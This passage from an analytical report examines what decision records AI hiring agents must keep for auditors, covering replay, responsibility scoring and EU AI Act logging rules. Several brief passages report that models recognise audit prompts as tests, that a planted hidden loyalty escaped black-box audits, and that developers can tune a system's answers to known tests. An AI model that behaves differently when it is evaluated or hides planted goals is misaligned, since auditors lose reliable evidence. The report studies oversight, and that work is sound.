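Another way out is to choose a measure that splitting can't change. Du and Chen (2026), in *Audita*, describe a system that grades each agent's responsibility for a harm from 0 to 1. It works from a tamper-evident record in which every message cites the earlier messages it acts on. The grade for a cause is

ρ = 1 / (|X| + |W|)

where X is a minimal set of messages whose removal would have averted the harm, and W is a set of other messages that one has to hold at their actual values for this to be true. An agent receives the highest grade of any such cause that includes one of its messages. If two agents each sent an order that was enough to cause the harm, one would have to remove both orders to avert it, so each agent gets 1/2. If the harm needed both orders, removing either would have averted it, and each agent gets 1.

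If one agent splits its order into three messages that have an effect only together, its responsibility doesn't change. Removing any one of the messages disables the whole order, so no minimal set contains two of them. Each minimal set that contained the order corresponds to sets of the same size with one of the three messages in its place. The grade depends only on these sizes, and the agent's responsibility is the highest grade among its messages, not their sum. The same argument in reverse applies to an agent that merges its messages.

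Measures that divide a fixed total behave differently. *Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) uses Shapley values, which average what each step adds to every combination of the other steps and sum to the total effect. If a harm needs one message from each of two agents, each message gets half of the total. If one agent splits its message into three, all of them necessary, each of the four messages gets a quarter, and that agent's share rises to three quarters although it did nothing different.

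Du and Chen's proof has two conditions. The model of the incident must be monotone, meaning that adding a cause can never prevent the harm, and the pieces must act only together. An agent that sends the same sufficient order twice violates the second condition. If both orders take effect, both must be removed to avert the harm, and by the formula above a lone culprit's grade drops from 1 to 1/2. So the result protects against splitting an order but not against repeating it. It also depends on the citations between messages, so a rule that relied on such grades could leave message size unspecified only if it required those citations.

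### Types and relations

*From Runtime Records to Legal Findings* (Janssen, 2026) sets out a criterion for when a record can support a legal finding, and links are also half of that criterion. Its starting point matches the definition of a settled question above. The criterion covers yes-or-no findings about particular events. To answer one, a record must contain, explicitly or in an equivalent form, both a typing, which assigns events to the category the law uses, such as "protected data", and the relation on which the answer depends, such as which data came from where or whose authority was valid at the time.

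Janssen applies this to a bare log of actions, times and permissions, and to four questions:

- Did protected data leave the controlled environment? The log shows that the agent sent something, but not whether the content was protected or the recipient was outside.
- Could a person have intervened? It shows that the action went ahead, but not whether anyone had the authority and the time to stop it.
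- Did an information barrier hold? It shows that one agent read a confidential file and another wrote to a trading desk, but not whether the message drew on the file.
- Was delegated authority valid when the agent used it? It shows the use, but not whether somebody had already withdrawn the authority.

The argument is sound but close to true by definition, since Janssen stipulates a log without types or relations and then picks questions that depend on them. It is most useful as a checklist. The log doesn't always need to include types from the start. An auditor can decide later whether an email contained health data if the employer keeps its text, but not if the employer keeps only the time and the recipient.

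A missing relation is harder to repair. *Observability for Delegated Execution in Agentic AI Systems* (Mishra and Sharad, 2026) gives a proposition about delegation, where one person or agent authorises another to act. Ordinary traces show who did what and which event triggered which, but the same trace can fit several accounts of which authorisation each action came under. If two hiring managers have authorised the same agent and it opens an applicant's medical note, the trace may not show which manager's authorisation it was acting on. Mishra and Sharad conclude that the system has to record the delegation when the action happens.

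*Auditable Agents* proves a similar result for missing fields. If a policy depends on a field that no relevant entry contains, such as prior approval, nobody can decide from the record whether the system complied, however many events it logged. The paper therefore allows three verdicts: comply, violate and undecidable. *A Logical Method for Policy Enforcement over Evolving Audit Logs* (2011) had already used a third truth value for facts that can't be determined from a log. Without this third option, an auditor could mistake a missing approval field for a missing approval, or for proof of compliance.

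Janssen's criterion excludes some of the questions auditors care about most. Fairness and non-discrimination are properties of many decisions together, so they can't be judged from a record of one decision, even a perfect one. Janssen also predicts that logging more events without types and relations will bring diminishing returns. Janssen has designed an experiment to test the criterion with three panels of experts, but has not reported results. One panel would get the bare log, the second would also get the origins of the data, and the third would get types and relations as well.

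### What a replay needs from the record

In the example with eight runs, the counterfactual question added only one fact, because anyone can recompute the outcome from the score and the gap rule. A language-model agent has no such rule. To find out whether applicant 31 lost a place because of a badly chosen search, an investigator has to run the agent again with a different search, and the new list may differ from the old one by chance alone.

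In *Causal Attribution for Agentic Decisions*, Mahale (2026) uses an artificial chain of four steps to work out what a record must contain to separate the two. A retrieval returns 0 or 1 with equal probability. A later action copies that value nine times in ten and otherwise takes the opposite value. The outcome is the average of the two values. A coin flip that affects nothing precedes each of these steps. In the recorded run, the retrieval returned 1, the action copied it, and the outcome was 1.

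Mahale compares three ways of measuring a step's effect. All three redo the step and measure how far the average outcome moves, but they differ in how they handle the later steps. The investigator can rerun those steps with new random numbers, rerun them with the random numbers from the recorded run, or keep them exactly as recorded.

| Step redone | Later steps choose afresh | Later steps reuse their random numbers | Later steps held fixed |
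|---|---|---|---|
| First coin flip | −0.50 | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieval | −0.50 | −0.50 | −0.25 |
| Second coin flip | −0.05 | 0 | 0 |
| Action | −0.05 | −0.05 | −0.05 |

When later steps draw new random numbers, the useless first coin flip appears to matter exactly as much as the retrieval, because redoing the flip also reruns the retrieval, and that changes the outcome. Mahale proves that the two effects are equal in every run of this chain, so more replays wouldn't separate them, but reusing the original random numbers does. The last column gives the retrieval's direct effect, and the difference between the last two columns is the part of its effect that passed through the action.

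Even so, a zero doesn't prove that a step did nothing. In about one run in ten, the action does the opposite of the retrieval. The outcome is then 0.5 whatever the retrieval returns, so the retrieval's effect with reused random numbers is exactly zero, although its direct effect has a size of 0.25. The cancellation is exact only because the two values have equal weight. A step that always makes the same choice also gets a zero, because redoing it changes nothing. The career-gap rule is such a step, so an investigator would have to switch it off to learn its effect.

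"Which step caused this?" can also have two good answers. *Causal Agent Replay* resamples the later steps and picks the last step at which redoing the choice still changes the result. Mahale applied that rule to 60 runs of the chain, and it picked the action every time. With reused random numbers, the retrieval had the largest effect in 52 of those runs. Mahale considers both answers defensible, since the first identifies the point where the outcome became inevitable and the second identifies the choice that made the difference. Anyone writing a list of audit questions would have to specify which of these they mean.

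From these measures Mahale derives a specification with twelve requirements, in cumulative levels.

| Level | What an investigator can do | What the record adds |
|---|---|---|
| L0 | monitor the system as a whole | documentation and logs at whatever detail the provider chooses |
| L1 | reconstruct the steps behind one decision | order and type of steps; inputs and outputs; a fixed rule that defines the outcome |
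| L2 | replay a step with a different action | source of each random number; probabilities at each draw; software and hardware versions; which tools are safe to rerun; outside data as the tools read it |
| L3 | defend the attribution in a dispute | logs kept as long as the documentation; a named holder for each part; effects with their signs, and how often a measure was undefined |

According to Mahale, most monitoring tools already reach L1, and the important step is from L1 to L2. The requirement on random numbers takes no extra work at the design stage but is impossible to add later. The most demanding requirement is to store the probabilities from which the model drew each token. A replay changes what the model has read, which changes these probabilities, so the same random number may select a different token. The best possible method selects the original token with probability 1 − d,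 where d is half the sum of the absolute differences between the two sets of probabilities. This is 82% at d = 0.18, but the method needs the original probabilities. When Mahale's tests reused only the random numbers, agreement ranged from 63% down to 0.4%, depending on vocabulary size and how concentrated the probabilities were.

These tests used artificial distributions, not a language model. No provider has tried the specification, and Mahale reasoned out the costs without measuring them. An experiment to test whether ordinary monitoring data shows which steps mattered has been fully designed but not run. Mahale's list of step types covers model calls, tool calls, retrievals, memory and branches, but not human decisions such as the recruiter's in the hiring pipeline. An investigator could replay the agent's shortlisting with the same random numbers, but could not replay the recruiter's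 decision that way.

### Questions nobody listed

A minimum that depends on a set of questions seems to require auditors to know their questions in advance, and often they can't. The history of software supports this concern. Zhao and colleagues examined the revisions of three widely used systems and found 21,642 made only to add log statements. They take these to be afterthoughts, presumably following a failure.

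But drafters need to foresee only the facts that questions will be about, not every question. Eight runs allow 256 different yes-or-no questions, if questions with the same answer in every run count as one. The employer can answer all 256 by storing three facts, but can't use those facts to answer a question about something else, such as whether a career gap was parental leave.

The rule most needs to cover facts that nobody can reconstruct afterwards, such as the results a search returned that morning, the authority under which the agent acted, and the recruiter's reason for swapping two names. Recording a score is less important, because an auditor can recalculate it if the employer has kept the application and the exact version of the model.

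If the employer keeps everything its software captures, an auditor can use that material to investigate questions that nobody expected. With the 200 applications on file, for example, the auditor can go back and check for parental leave. Extra entries never make a record coarser, but keeping them adds cost and privacy risk, and they can't supply facts the software didn't capture. *A Logical Method for Policy Enforcement over Evolving Audit Logs* lists several things a log may lack, including matters of judgement, facts held at another site and past events that nobody logged. The number of entries is also a poor guide to how much information a log contains. On one of the systems they tested, Zhao and colleagues matched the developers' own logs with 5% as many entries.

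A workable minimum would combine a published list of questions with a list of facts to record when each decision is made. A regulator could test it by running cases with known answers, giving auditors only the records, and counting the questions they can settle. *Auditable Agents* proposes such a measure, the share of policies that are decidable from the record. A share alone would be too lenient, since auditors may be able to settle 19 questions out of 20 but not the one that applicant 31 is asking. The rule would have to name some questions that auditors must be able to settle from every record, and add to them as new kinds of dispute arise. Each addition would help only with later decisions, because the employer can't retroactively record what it didn't capture.

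## Which audit questions need a record, and what it must contain

An auditor can learn a lot about the hiring pipeline without records of its past decisions, by submitting invented applications and seeing which ones reach the shortlist. The case for making employers keep decision records therefore depends largely on whether auditors are entitled to ask questions that such tests can't answer.

### The case for testing results

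The best examples for this view come from medicine. Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century without understanding how it works, and why lithium stabilises mood is still uncertain, yet both drugs helped patients. Explanations have also misled doctors. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy because of a theory that removing as much tissue as possible would make breast cancer less likely to return, until clinical trials showed that the theory was false. A regulator who applied this lesson to AI would approve a system for a specific task once tests showed that it did the task better than the alternatives, and would worry less about why. A plausible explanation could even do harm if it persuaded people to trust an untested system.

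*Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026) shows how much such tests can establish about hiring. The researchers gave each of 14 language models 24,024 pairs of invented applicants for real entry-level jobs. Each pair had the same education, work history, age and gender, but one applicant had a distinctively Black name and the other a distinctively white one. The model answered "yes" or "no" to offering each applicant a phone interview, without giving a reason. GPT-3.5-turbo, from 2023, accepted only the white-named applicant in 953 pairs and only the Black-named applicant in 443. The difference of 510 is 2.12% of all pairs. None of the 13 later models significantly favoured white names, and several favoured Black names, by up to 3.01 percentage points.

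Written reasons would probably not have revealed this bias, because the record for any one of the 953 pairs could have contained a believable reason for rejecting the Black-named applicant. The bias shows up only when somebody submits the same application under another name.

*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (Cen and Alur, 2024) argues that every auditor should have at least black-box access, which means choosing a system's inputs and seeing its outputs. With that access, an auditor can test a system before anyone uses it and try situations that have never come up. The same test works on systems with different internal designs, and the provider doesn't have to hand over its code or data. *Auditing AI*, by Cen, Fabrizio and colleagues, compares this kind of testing to crash-testing a car. It points out that the same training data can produce either a discriminatory hiring model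 or a fair one, so an auditor has to test the finished model to know which it is. AI can also do some of the testing. In *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model* (2026), GPT-6 Astra looks for planted flaws in medical models with only a calculator and a function that returns their predictions.

Doctors often find out whether a treatment worked, but the employer will never find out how applicant 31 would have done the job. An auditor can test whether the pipeline treats two names differently, but to measure its error rate, the auditor needs correct answers to compare with, and for rejected applicants there usually aren't any.

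### What outside tests miss

A test result holds only for the use tested. A neural network trained to predict deaths from pneumonia ranked patients with asthma as low-risk. These patients did die less often, but only because hospitals sent them straight to intensive care. The network could pass an accuracy test on hospital data and still be dangerous for deciding which patients to send home. Defenders of testing can reasonably reply that the hospital should test it for that decision.

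The format of a question can affect the result. Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, sent five models 40,726 requests to rate one person, make a yes-or-no decision, or rank four people. The people were job applicants, borrowers and emergency patients. None of the 36 planned demographic comparisons remained statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. But in rankings that disguised the purpose of the test, the candidate listed first gained 0.11 positions on average, an effect at least comparable to the largest demographic one. When the four applications differed only in a hobby or in names suggesting different races, the models ranked them equal every time. Asked afterwards what such a request was for, the models called it a fairness or bias test 89% of the time. An auditor who uses otherwise identical applications may therefore learn only how a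 model behaves in an obvious audit.

Vohra and Ravikiran conclude that an audit certifies only the interface and wording it tests. In Gao and colleagues' test, models judged one application at a time, whereas the hiring agent searches 160 and picks ten. A model that passed that test might still favour whichever application it opened first. An auditor could also test for this bias, but would need a record to know how early in the sequence the agent opened application 31.

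*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) gives several more reasons to doubt that black-box testing is enough. There are too many possible inputs to try them all, so tests can prove that a fault exists but can't rule one out. Auditors also can't study the parts of a system separately. In the hiring pipeline, they couldn't tell a rejection by the licence filter from a rejection by the agent. A developer who knows the tests can correct the system's answers to them without fixing the underlying fault. Explanations that auditors infer from outputs alone are often wrong about causes.

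Casper and colleagues therefore want auditors to have two further kinds of access. White-box access lets auditors inspect the model's weights and internal activity, and retrain it. Outside-the-box access covers documents, code, training data and the company's own test results. Suppose an auditor suspects that a model panders to its users' politics. An auditor who can only query the model can only collect examples of its answers. It would be stronger evidence against pandering if no classifier could predict a user's politics from the model's internal activity.

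Later experiments on outside testing had mixed results. In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (2026), outside tests failed to reveal a model's planted loyalty until the auditors knew whom it favoured. But in *AuditBench* (2026), the most successful tools for finding hidden behaviours worked from outside and beat those that read the model's internal activity. *White Box Evidence Packages for Policy Audit Reports* (2026) tests whether a language model writing an audit report relies on internal evidence from the wrong case.

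A model's weights, like its code, don't show what happened in a particular run, so none of this is yet an argument for decision records. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026) classes logs, the prompts in force and traces of tool calls separately, as grey-box access, which an employer can have even if the provider doesn't share the model's internals. (Casper and colleagues use "grey-box" for a partial view of those internals.) *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) also calls for incident reports, meeting notes and decision logs in addition to access to the models.

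### Sorting the auditor's questions

A test case starts a new run, so it can show how the pipeline treats an application like 31's but may not show what happened to 31's own, which is usually what a complaint is about. This matters little for simple software such as the filter, because an auditor can rerun it on the stored application. It matters when the outcome depended on chance, on data that has since changed, or on a person.

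| Question | What outside tests can do | What a record has to add |
|---|---|---|
| Does the scoring model rate women below men with the same qualifications? | settle it | nothing |
| Does an empty licence field always lead to removal? | settle it, if the auditor thinks of trying it | nothing, though a copy of the rule would save time |
| How often would the agent shortlist applicant 31? | settle it by repeated runs | the original applications, instructions and software versions |
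| Did the filter remove women at twice the rate of men for this vacancy? | show how the filter works, but not who applied | removals and applications by sex |
| Did the agent's search miss applicant 58? | show that such a miss is possible | the search phrases and results |
| Did the recruiter open any applications before approving the list? | nothing | the recruiter's actions |
| Why did 112 take the last place rather than 31? | show which changes would alter the result in new runs | the comparison made at the time, with its ground |

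An auditor would want both kinds of evidence for the last question. If the record lists 31's short experience as the reason, the auditor can run the decision again several times with longer experience and see whether 31 makes the list more often.

The first premise of the case for a recording requirement is therefore true, but for fewer questions than one might expect. Tests and totals can largely answer questions about discrimination. Gao and colleagues report that in June 2026 a federal judge in California ruled that the software company Workday must face class-action claims that its screening algorithms discriminated against Black applicants, women and older workers. Such claims concern patterns across many applicants. Records matter most for questions about what happened to one applicant and what people did. Even Cen and Alur accept that black-box tests can't reveal what developers intended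 or whether they followed good practice, and may not give a person what they need for legal recourse.

### The evidence behind a verdict

*Auditable Agents* starts from the verdict an auditor has to reach and works back to the evidence. It writes the verdict as

V = (s, c, ν, r, σ)

where s is the action under audit, c its context, ν whether it complied with a stated policy, r who was responsible, and σ how well the system protects the record against alteration. Each part corresponds to one of five dimensions of auditability.

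| Dimension | Auditor's question | Main measures |
|---|---|---|
| Action recoverability | What happened? | share of relevant actions that appear in the record; average share of the necessary fields for each |
| Lifecycle coverage | In what context? | share of phases, such as retries and approvals, that appear; how much is missing |
| Policy checkability | Did it comply? | share of policies that the record can settle |
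| Responsibility attribution | Who was responsible? | share of actions with a full chain back to whoever started them |
| Evidence integrity | Can one trust the record? | four levels, from no protection to digital signatures |

*Auditable Agents* counts a run as auditable if it reaches a threshold on each of seven measures, but it leaves the thresholds to each deployment and gives no guidance on where to set them. A log can also score highly and still lack records an auditor needs. Suppose the hiring agent makes four searches, opens 24 applications and saves one list, which the recruiter approves. That makes 30 actions. The log includes all of them except the approval, so its action coverage is 29/30, or 97%. For each search, it records two of the four necessary fields, the tool and the time, but not the search phrase or the results. It has every field for the other 25 actions, so the average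 share of fields is (25 × 1 + 4 × 0.5) / 29, or 93%. Both figures are high, but an auditor can't find out why the agent missed applicant 58 or whether anyone approved the list.

The proposition about missing fields in *Auditable Agents* shows why such a small gap can matter so much. Without an approval field, auditors can't check any policy that requires approval. The proof takes one line, and *Auditable Agents* acknowledges that the result isn't deep.

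Whether an auditor needs a field to check a policy can depend on the run. If the shortlist never left the system, nobody broke a rule against sending out unapproved lists, and the auditor can tell without the approval field. So the proposition is a good warning about missing fields, but drafters should also check which runs a missing field leaves in doubt.

Three kinds of evidence support the paper's argument, and its authors helped build the tools behind all three. The first tool scanned six prominent open-source agent projects and reported 617 security findings, 269 of them critical. Nearly two-thirds involved tools that accept unchecked input from the language model. The scan measured security weaknesses, not missing records, so it doesn't establish that projects with such weaknesses also keep poor records, though that is reasonable to suspect.

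The second tool is a firewall that checks each tool call before it runs and writes a signed record. It added a median of 8.3 milliseconds per call, while a typical model response takes 1 to 30 seconds. It stopped all 48 attacks in a test set and raised false alarms on 1.2% of 500 harmless calls. The third tool is for cases where the logs are missing. It hides statistical signals in the text that agents write, so an auditor can later work out which agent wrote which part. It attributed 82% to 87% of the text correctly in the main tests, but only 21% to 25% when the researchers removed all agent identifiers. Nobody has yet used the framework to audit one system from start to finish.

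The 8.3 milliseconds are good evidence that recording tool calls takes little time. But such a firewall records actions but not the reasons for them, and none of the five dimensions requires a list of alternatives. A run could therefore get full marks on all five and still leave applicant 31 without an answer, unless a policy required such a list.

### What a later reader has to be able to do

Brandes (2026), in *Record Sufficiency*, starts instead from the person who reads the record later. The paper deals with decisions that give something a status, such as "accepted" or "released", when the matter wasn't obvious. A record of such a decision is sufficient if it is true and if someone who has only the record and the items it cites can do four things: explain the status, see its limits, re-derive the decision (or see why that is impossible), and challenge it. Brandes argues that this takes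 answers to ten questions:

1. What did somebody assert, and who was it?
2. Why was the matter not already settled?
3. On what material did the decision rest?
4. Who or what decided?
5. Under which rule, and how did the decider apply it?
6. What status resulted, and where and for how long does it hold?
7. What does the status not establish?
8. What must stay true for it to hold?
9. Can a reader re-derive the decision, and which parts can't anyone repeat?
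10. Where can someone challenge it, and on what grounds?

Each question is on the list because at least one of the four uses fails without it. For example, if the hiring record has no answer to the seventh, another manager may take "rejected" to mean "unqualified". Each question is therefore useful, but the ten aren't enough for hiring, because none of them covers which other options the decider compared, although the artifact in *Brain API* has a place for those options.

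Brandes also separates four properties of a record. Conformance is what software can check without understanding the decision, such as whether a field is empty. Adequacy means that the answers are specific enough to use. "Other candidates were a better match" fills the field for applicant 31's rejection, but it would fit every rejected applicant, and only a reader would notice that. Fidelity means that the record is true, including about the grounds the decider relied on at the time. Merits concern whether the decision was right. A sufficient record needs adequacy and fidelity, but the decision it describes can still be wrong.

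*Auditable Agents* uses "record fidelity" to mean the average share of necessary fields present in each recorded action. A record could score 100% on that measure even if it listed a reference nobody had read as the reason for applicant 31's rejection. That record would have no fidelity in Brandes's sense, which is close to what "faithfulness" means here.

To test what software can check, Brandes wrote three invented records, about a dataset label, the release of an image and a change to a clinical trial, and made 164 versions of them with one defect each. Validation against the format's template rejected all 51 versions that lacked a required section. It accepted the other 113, which had empty fields, missing specialist fields or contradictions, such as a rule that cites evidence the record doesn't list. Three additional checks caught all 113. This was guaranteed because Brandes designed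 both the checks and the defects, so the results don't show how often validation would catch errors in real records. A more useful finding is that the template accepts a record in which all 19 fields that should answer the ten questions are empty.

Two more invented records passed every check. In one, Brandes rewrote a dissenting vote as agreement, which an auditor could detect only with a second record that the decider didn't write. The other accurately described a mistaken decision. The decider had taken a rule for changes made after a trial began enrolling patients and applied it to a change made before the trial started. A reader who applies the rule to the listed evidence gets a different answer and can see where to object.

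### Statements of reasons under the Digital Services Act

The EU's Digital Services Act already requires reasons for a very large number of individual decisions. A hosting service that restricts a user's content or account must send the user a statement of reasons. Online platforms also submit these statements to a public database, in a format with 35 fields.

Brandes compared the format with the ten questions. The format fully covers four of them: the material, the decider, the rule and the resulting status. It partly covers what somebody asserted and what the status doesn't establish. It has no field for why the matter was unsettled, what the status depends on, whether anyone can re-derive the decision, or how to challenge it. The law requires the statement sent to the user to include information about redress, so the lack of a field for challenges affects only the public version.

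Brandes then examined 25 real statements, one from each of 25 platforms. In 18 of them, no free text explained why the content broke the rule, although the format has a field for this and Brandes had expected most statements to use it properly. Most of these 18 only restated the rule or the category, or described the process. On a stricter reading, 24 of the 25 lacked an explanation. Only two statements touched on any of the four questions for which the format has no field. One platform entered "VIDE", French for "empty", as the facts it had relied on. Another wrote that it didn't know the date of the content and had entered the date of the decision instead so that the upload would work.

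The sample is only 25 statements from a database of more than 4.7 billion, and 23 of them date from a single day. A language model graded them, and Brandes, who also devised the questions, checked the grades. Nobody has repeated the grading independently. But the problem with "VIDE" is obvious, and an employer under pressure to fill in 200 forms could easily do the same. Auditors can catch some uninformative entries by comparing records. Brandes found that the example records supplied with the format used identical wording about challenges in five unrelated fields of work. A regulator could similarly search an employer's records for grounds that recur word for word.

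### A record for applicant 31

The invented record below answers Brandes's ten questions and adds the steps of the run and the alternatives compared.

| Field | Entry | Question it settles |
|---|---|---|
| Request | The hiring manager asked for the ten best applicants for vacancy 18. | What did the pipeline have to decide? |
| Status | Applicant 31 is not on the shortlist. This applies to vacancy 18 only. | What was the result, and how far does it extend? |
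| Reason for a judgement | Applicants 31 and 112 scored 70 and 71, and no rule settled the last place. | Was it a close decision? |
| Material | Stored copy of application 31. The software read page 1 of 3. Job description, version 2. | What information did the pipeline have? |
| Steps | Passed the licence filter. Scored 70. The agent opened the application at 10:42:07 and saved a list without it at 10:58. | At which step did the application drop out? |
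| Alternatives | The agent compared 14 applicants in writing. The nearest rival was 112. Linked lists give the searches, the 37 removals and the three unreadable files. | Whom did 31 lose to, and whom did the agent never consider? |
| Rule and ground | The instruction was to prefer longer experience of managing a team. Applicant 112 has five years and 31 has two. | Why 112 rather than 31? |
| Deciders | The agent and model, with versions, acting for the hiring manager. The recruiter opened four of the ten shortlisted applications, did not open 31, and approved the list at 11:20. | Who was responsible, and did a person look at the application? |
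| Limits | The result does not show that applicant 31 is unqualified. | What should later readers not infer? |
| Conditions | The extracted fields are correct and the job requirements have not changed. | What would undermine the decision? |
| Replay | An auditor can recalculate the score and rerun the agent from saved inputs, random numbers and probabilities, but can't rerun the recruiter's approval. | Which parts can an auditor repeat? |
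| Challenge | Write to the HR manager within 14 days about a misread application, a wrongly applied rule or discrimination. A different recruiter will review it. | Where can the applicant object, and on what grounds? |
| Time of writing | The agent's entries date from 10:58 and the recruiter's from 11:20. Both carry digital signatures. | Did anyone add the reasons later? |

The entry about the material may be the most valuable to applicant 31. The software read only the first of three pages, so the "two years" in the ground may be wrong. The decision could be a mistake even if every line of the record is true. If the second page lists four more years of managing a team, the applicant has a strong objection and knows where to send it.

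The agent's reason for its decision is harder to verify. If the agent wrote that it chose on experience, an auditor can't tell from that alone whether it did. The list of alternatives is also hard to verify, because the agent may have considered a fifteenth applicant without recording it.

A full record also names applicant 112, whose details applicant 31 has no obvious right to see. The employer could give the regulator the full record and send applicant 31 a version whose only detail about the other applicant is the relevant difference, three more years of managing a team.

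Most of the 200 applicants need a much shorter record. The request, the instructions, the software versions and the way to object are the same for everyone, so the employer can store them once. For the 37 applications that the filter removed, Brandes's approach would require only an ordinary log entry, because the rule left nothing to judge. With that entry and the stored application, applicant 77 can point out that the licence was in the cover letter. The agent never opened 136 of the 160 applications that received a score. For these, the record should list the score under "ground" and state that the agent didn't open the application. If the form required a personal reason for every rejection, the agent would have to invent one for each of these applications.

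## Minimum recording rules for AI, trading, cars and aircraft

A European Union law that covers hiring software requires logs but leaves their contents almost entirely to the provider. Regulators of financial trading, cars and aircraft set numerical minimums for how much detail records must contain.

### What the EU AI Act requires

The strictest duties in the EU's AI Act apply to "high-risk" systems. *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues, 2026) examines a hiring pipeline much like the one here. That pipeline is high-risk because Annex III, the Act's list of high-risk uses, includes systems that filter job applications and evaluate candidates.

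The recording duty is in Article 12. According to the European Commission's *Article 12*, a high-risk system must be technically able to log events automatically over its lifetime. The logs must cover events relevant to three purposes:

- identifying situations in which the system may present a risk or undergo a substantial modification;
- post-market monitoring, meaning the provider's checks on the system after it goes on sale;
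- the deployer's monitoring of the system in use.

The law sets a fixed minimum for logs from only one kind of system, remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd against a watchlist. These logs must record the start and end of each use, the reference database, the input data that led to a match, and the people who verified the results. Even this minimum doesn't include alternatives. If a face resembles three people on the watchlist and the system matches it to one, the log doesn't have to include the other two or how closely they resembled the face.

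Other articles cover what happens to the logs and what the employer owes the applicant.

| Provision | Who has the duty | Duty |
|---|---|---|
| Article 19 | provider | keep the logs for at least six months |
| Article 26(6) | deployer | keep the logs for at least six months |
| Article 21(2) | provider | give authorities access to the logs on a reasoned request |
| Article 86 | deployer | explain the AI system's role and the main elements of the decision to an affected person |

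Spain's AI supervisory agency, AESIA (2025), reproduces both retention rules in a guide to record-keeping. Firms must keep logs for at least six months, and longer if the system's purpose requires it, though other laws, especially on data protection, may set a different period. Each firm has to keep only the logs under its control. Mahale notes that the text of Article 21(2) on artificialintelligenceact.eu limits access to the logs of high-risk systems in a similar way. In the hiring pipeline, the provider might keep the record of the agent's searches while the employer keeps the record of the recruiter's approval, and no one has to keep a record of the whole run.

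The provider must keep its technical documentation for ten years, but the minimum for logs is six months. Five years after the vacancy, an auditor might therefore be able to find out how the pipeline was supposed to work but not what it did with application 31.

### Who sets the level of detail

For hiring systems, Article 12 requires only that logging provide a level of traceability "appropriate to the intended purpose of the system". It doesn't specify which steps to distinguish, which fields an entry needs or how precise its times should be. Mahale traced the three purposes to the articles they refer to and found that all three concern the system as a whole, such as whether it presents a risk and how it performs over its lifetime. A provider could log enough for these purposes and still be unable to tell which search or model call determined a disputed decision.

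The Act requires a description of how the software components "build on or feed into each other". The provider writes this description of the design before selling the system. An auditor could learn from it that the agent receives 160 scores, but not which applications the agent opened on the day.

The law leaves the detail to technical standards. A provider that follows a harmonised standard, meaning one that the EU has officially recognised for this purpose, is presumed to comply with the law. Mahale checked the Commission's request to the European standards bodies for the missing detail. The request's entire specification for record-keeping is 32 words long and refers back to the law, requiring the standards to cover all the elements in Article 12.

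The official guidance supports Mahale's reading. AESIA advises organisations to record the information that their own evaluation identifies as necessary. Its guide, which isn't binding, lists common attributes of records, such as an identifier and the context of an event, only as examples. *ComplianceAtlas* (2026), which describes a tool for finding compliance gaps, treats six fields as mandatory: system ID, timestamp, input reference, output, operator ID and risk flags. Those fields are sensible for a hiring log, but no list in Article 12 contains them.

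The provider's freedom has limits. The risks covered by the Act include risks to fundamental rights, so a provider would find it hard to argue that the licence filter's removals are irrelevant if the filter might remove women at twice the rate of men. Janssen sees another limit in Article 14, which requires effective human oversight. A log that doesn't show whether anyone could have intervened is not evidence of such oversight, although Janssen accepts that it may still satisfy part of Article 12's recording duty.

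None of these provisions requires a record of the alternatives considered. The European Commission's *Article 86* comes closest, because the "main elements" of a decision about the last place on a shortlist arguably include why another applicant got it. But it entitles applicant 31 only to an explanation from the employer, which the employer could give without having kept a record of the agent's comparisons.

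### When the rules apply

These duties were due to apply to hiring systems from 2 August 2026. A month earlier, EU lawmakers adopted Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, which postponed them. The text on EUR-Lex sets two new dates:

- 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III, including hiring;
- 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws already regulate, such as medical devices.

Cooley, a law firm, identifies the late arrival of technical standards as the main reason for the first postponement.

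Systems already on the market before the relevant date are covered only if their design changes significantly afterwards. Providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 whether or not the design changes. Cooley reads the exemption for existing systems as applying to a whole type and model, so a vendor could keep selling new copies. A private employer could then buy a hiring tool in 2029 that has no Article 12 logs, if the vendor launched it before December 2027 and hasn't significantly changed its design. Replacing the tool's language model might count as a significant change, and vendors are likely to do that often.

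The start date of Article 86 is less clear. Mahale argues that it has applied since 2 August 2026, because it sits in a chapter that lawmakers didn't postpone. On this view, applicants have had a right to an explanation since then, but nobody has to keep the logs that could support one until sixteen months after that date. But a working paper from the Council of the EU, written while the postponement was still a proposal, points out that the article that classifies systems as high-risk is also postponed. Until that article applies, no system counts as high-risk. Article 86 covers only high-risk systems, so applicant 31 probably can't use it yet. The paper isn't binding, but its argument follows the text of the law closely.

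### The two draft standards

Two logging standards are in preparation. The European one, prEN 18229-1, is intended to support Article 12. *AI trustworthiness framework*, from the European standards organisation CEN, contains the opening clauses of the May 2026 draft. National standards bodies began reviewing the draft on 28 May, and CEN plans to publish the final version in May 2027. The European standard refers to the other one, an international standard called ISO/IEC 24970. National bodies voted on a draft of it between November 2025 and February 2026, and CEN plans to publish a European edition in June 2027. If both are published on time, providers of hiring systems will have about six months to adopt them.

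Mahale had not seen the European draft and acknowledged that it might specify the missing detail. Clause 5.2.2 of the draft leaves it to the provider to determine the level of traceability that suits the system's purpose. The provider must then assess possible harms, some of which lead to extra requirements. For example, if a harm is irreversible, the firm must keep logs until someone can identify the harm and its source. Losing a job opportunity may well be irreversible, so a hiring firm could have to keep logs for more than six months.

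The draft also defines traceability, which the Act doesn't. For the purposes of Article 12, it means being able to reconstruct from the logs how the system was functioning, well enough to verify that it matched the version on sale and stayed within its intended purpose. These are two yes-or-no questions, so the minimum record can be very coarse. A run in which the agent overlooked applicant 58 could leave the same record as one in which it didn't, because in both runs the system matched the version on sale and stayed within its intended purpose.

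Some of the draft's definitions are more useful to auditors. For example, an event can be an expected change that doesn't happen. If the provider instructs recruiters to open every shortlisted application, failing to open one could be an event worth logging.

The international draft also leaves the choice of events to the firm. CEN's *Artificial intelligence* (2025) requires firms to select events according to risk and to make timestamps as accurate as "appropriate" for the event and the system's purpose. The firm has to explain and justify its criteria in the technical documentation, so an auditor can challenge them. For example, a provider that logs software errors but not searches would have to justify that choice in writing.

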